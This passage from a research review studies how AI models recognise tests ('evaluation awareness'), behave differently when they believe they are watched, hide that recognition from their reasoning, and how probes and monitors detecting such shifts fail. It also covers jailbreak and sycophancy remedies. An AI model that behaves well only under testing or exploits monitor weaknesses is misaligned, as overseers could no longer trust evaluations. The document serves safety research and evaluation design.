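A tester can use fewer contexts by choosing ones more likely to cause a flip, such as long conversations that keep pushing in one direction. If 2 per cent of these flip the model, testing 149 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one flip. But the result no longer estimates how often flips occur in ordinary use.

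### The belief that a conversation is a test

Testing a model in more contexts won't help if they all look like tests, because a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested could pass every one. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". It is an important case for studying flips because a single cue might change much of a model's behaviour.

Models can recognise many tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance), and in each commercial family the newest model did best. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes instead of questions and found that awareness rose smoothly with size across 15 open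 models.

It is harder to measure whether models consider on their own that they might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5 per cent of the time when asked after an interaction, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent. A fall in spontaneous mentions is therefore not evidence that a model has become less aware of being tested.

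Probes that read a model's internal states have problems too. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that probes could separate test prompts from real conversations in all six open models they studied, but the readings barely predicted which replies would mention a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such probes mostly respond to the standard layout of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts, so a probe that appears to detect awareness of a test may only be detecting multiple-choice questions.

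To get a clearer signal, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 27B to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then added a sentence to the system prompt stating that the conversation was an evaluation, deployment (ordinary use), or not an evaluation. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the symbol.

| Prompts | No statement | Evaluation | Deployment | Not an evaluation |
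|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Formatting instructions (IFEval) | 2.8 | 51.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

For harmful requests, one sentence raised the rate from 5 to 94 per cent. The statement about deployment had a much smaller effect than the statement that this was not an evaluation, perhaps because a model can be deployed and tested at the same time. On AgentHarm, where the model acts as an agent and uses tools, the statement that this was an evaluation raised the rate only from 0 to 6.3 per cent. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this small increase to the difference in format between AgentHarm and the training prompts.

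The symbol shows how the model classified a conversation. It doesn't show whether the rest of its behaviour changed as well.

### Whether behaviour changes like a switch

Several experiments have tried to change a model's awareness of being tested and observe the effect on its behaviour. In one that Donnelly and colleagues describe, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (notes in code about the kind of data it handles) during tests but not in ordinary use. They then steered its activations toward deployment, which, according to Kaplan, made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that steering can undo a difference deliberately trained into a model, but a difference that arises by itself may work differently.

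In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the reasoning of similar models until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in test-like contexts, by 7.0 percentage points for a Nemotron model and 65.3 for a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

Results from models without such special training are mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against an internal feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steered open models toward or away from awareness of being tested, and according to Donnelly and colleagues, the effects varied in size and direction. They also cite work by Knecht and colleagues in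 which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on open reasoning models' answers.

The type of test a model infers may explain some of this variation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3 32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as an ability test than when it treated it as a safety test. Treating a request as a test can therefore shift behaviour in opposite directions, depending on the type of test.

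*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether the change is a switch or a gradient. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues identified the neurons, or individual units in a model's layers, whose activity in QwQ-32B differed most between sentences about being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed increasing numbers of these neurons at their average activity from the rest of the reasoning. On AgentHarm, fixing 1,000 neurons sharply reduced mentions of tests but left refusals of harmful requests almost unchanged. As they fixed more neurons, mentions stayed near zero while refusals kept falling. If one switch controlled both, mentions and refusals should have changed together.

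Most of the fall in refusals had little to do with what the model wrote about tests. On a second benchmark, the missing text explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall. About half came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal, which Feng and colleagues measured by repeating the experiment with an adjusted change:

Δ′ = Δ − (r · Δ)r

Here Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and r is a vector of length 1 in the direction that represents refusal. If Δ is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the adjusted change is (0, 4), which has no component along r. With this adjustment, mentions of tests remained rare and about half of the lost refusals returned.

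Steering against a model's awareness of being tested might also weaken refusal directly, so more misbehavior after steering doesn't necessarily show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. This problem applies to steering experiments in general, and it casts doubt on the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence so far suggests that a single sentence can switch how a model classifies a conversation, while its behaviour changes more gradually and for several reasons. The switch also does not look like a choice between two stable states. Resampling made little difference to how often Donnelly's model produced the symbol. This suggests that each prompt falls on one side of a threshold and that chance rarely determines the outcome. Researchers could use the removal test to check for a lasting state by deleting the statement about evaluation but keeping the replies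 that followed it.

Testers can also remove some of the cues. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Deleting instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models.

### What a monitor can still use

A monitor for a deployed model has to detect flips as conversations develop. A truth probe alone is not enough, because Gemma's probe readings inverted on the subjects under discussion.

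Developers can check a probe on the kind of conversation it will monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies long contexts and conversations with many turns as difficult for probes. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe trained on three-line contexts performed near chance on complete conversations. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) argues that a probe for a varied concept needs more training examples, even if the concept is easy to detect.

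A high score can come from a shortcut. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' benchmarks, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the § symbol with a score of 0.973. Across four benchmarks, the best versions of three methods for reading activations had median scores of only 0.63 to 0.72.

A monitor can also check a probe during a conversation by adding statements known to be true or false to a copy of the conversation and testing whether the probe still scores the true ones higher. Some statements should be about the subject under discussion, where an inversion is most likely.

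A monitor can check for flips without access to activations by repeatedly questioning the model. At regular intervals, it copies the conversation, asks the model in that copy about facts that nothing said so far could reasonably change, and records the log-odds of the answers. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Requiring a second check to confirm each alarm reduces this to about 1 per cent if the errors are independent. Two checks on the same context may share an error, so the real improvement would be smaller.

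A monitor can measure how much a model's history affects its answer by comparing that answer with one from a fresh copy of the model. The copy gets the current request and the facts needed to answer it, but not the model's earlier replies. The monitor also has to compare fresh copies with one another to find how often they disagree by chance. These comparisons at least double the compute needed for each reply checked, so they may be practical only for a sample of replies or for important decisions. They also can't detect a change in the weights, because the copy has the same weights.

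A threshold formula could give some warning before an answer changes. In the earlier example where the log-odds were −4 + √N, the answer changed after 16 examples, but the log-odds reached −1 after 9. An alarm set at −1 would go off seven examples before the change. But the formula has to be fitted to each behaviour first, and real conversations are much less tidy than lists of consistent examples.

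If a model has stable states, slow recovery from a small disturbance should be another sign that a flip is near. In the group of beliefs with k = 1.5, each round multiplies a small disturbance by k(1 − m²). With no outside evidence, this factor is 0.39, so the disturbance halves in less than one round. At h = 0.20, just before the flip, the factor is 0.87 and halving takes about five rounds. A monitor could add a mild objection to a copy of the conversation and count the replies until the log-odds return to their old value. This prediction comes only from the equation and would need testing on real models.

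### Remedies and their costs

Consistency training tries to make a model less sensitive to irrelevant cues. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model respond to a plain prompt, then trained it to respond the same way when the prompt also contained such a cue. The cue might be a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to fulfil a harmful request, or a user's preference for a wrong answer. One version trains the model to produce the same reply, and another trains it to have similar activations.

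When the user suggested a wrong answer, both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts without making the models less accurate on the plain questions. The jailbreak results were less even. The table shows averages over two tests of harmful requests and two of harmless ones, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off.

| Training target | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
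| Similar activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Same reply | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the two tests of harmful requests, training on replies cut the success rate from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests. These requests looked harmful, so the increase would probably be smaller in ordinary use, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce it.

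The method reinforces whatever the model already does on plain prompts, including any bad behaviour, so the researchers kept only examples where the original response was safe. It also deals with cues in a single prompt. In the equation m = tanh(k·m + h), it reduces how much an irrelevant cue adds to h, but may not change k, the strength of the feedback from earlier replies. Training on pairs of long conversations that differ only in the model's earlier replies might reduce k.

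A model's persona movement can be limited by constraining its activations while it runs. For example, capping activations along the Assistant Axis more than halved harmful replies to persona prompts without lowering ability scores. But changing activations can have side effects. When Feng and colleagues suppressed neurons associated with tests, the model refused less.

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a system for agents whose personas change over time, has a test design that would suit caps on persona movement. It tests whether each persona revision takes effect where it should, and whether it has no effect where the situation is out of scope, the cues are too weak or an exception applies. A cap should likewise stop a model from becoming a harmful character but still let it write a villain's dialogue or argue an assigned side in a debate. Even a well-designed cap is of limited use, because a model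 can accept a false claim while remaining an ordinary assistant.

For agents that work over long periods, developers can also choose what the memory keeps. Removing old text removes its influence, and in Kaplanski's loops, changes lasted less often when the inserted passage dropped out of the context. But a short memory loses information that users need. *RealCompanion* (2026) studied ten long histories of real conversations with an AI companion. The last thousand turns contained everything necessary for only 31 per cent of the questions that depended on memory. Reaching 95 per cent took ten thousand turns, more than nine of the ten histories contained. Most messages concerned the present and needed nothing from earlier, so the loss would mostly affect a minority of replies.

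A selective memory might avoid some of this loss by keeping what the user said and what documents and tools reported, with the source of each item, and leaving out the model's own conclusions. Shnaidman's results offer some support, since a neutral summary usually restored the original answers. A fresh copy of the model should write the summary, because a model that has flipped could put its new view into the notes and pass it on to later conversations. One drawback is that the agent has to work out its conclusions again, and it may also forget commitments it has made.

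### Warranted and unwarranted changes

A model whose beliefs never changed would pass every test for flips, but its false beliefs would also persist despite good evidence against them. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training could teach a model to ignore too much. Tests and remedies therefore need to distinguish changes that the evidence justifies from those it does not.

The simplest measure compares how often a sound argument corrects a wrong answer with how often an unsound argument overturns a right one. A model with rates of 80 and 20 per cent distinguishes good arguments from bad ones fairly well, while a model with 20 per cent for both doesn't distinguish them at all. Agent tasks can measure this too. In the set-shifting test, an agent has to judge from the results, without help from the prompts, which group of tools is currently reliable, and be willing to switch.

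When the strength of the evidence is known, an experimenter can also check whether a change has the right size:

update ratio = measured change in log-odds / change required by Bayes' rule

Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees. The log-odds should fall by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, from 2.20 to 0.81, which leaves the model 69 per cent confident. If its confidence instead falls to 30 per cent, the log-odds have dropped by 3.04. The update ratio, which is the actual drop divided by the warranted one, is then 2.2. A ratio near 1 is warranted, a higher one is an overreaction, and one near 0 means the advice had almost no effect. The Gemma model that gave too much weight to opposing advice had a ratio of about 2.6.

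In open-ended conversations, nobody knows exactly how strong an argument is, but an experimenter can keep the argument the same and vary things that shouldn't matter, such as how insistently the user states it or whether a note credits it to the model itself. Any resulting difference in the model's answer is unwarranted, whatever the right answer is. Pairs of prompts that differ only in these ways could improve consistency training, if developers also included prompts that add real evidence and trained the model to change its answer on those.

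A warranted change should also reverse when the reason for it is removed. In the adviser example, the experimenter could reveal that the advice came from a coin toss. The model's confidence should then return to 90 per cent, and any remaining gap measures how much of the change persists without that reason.
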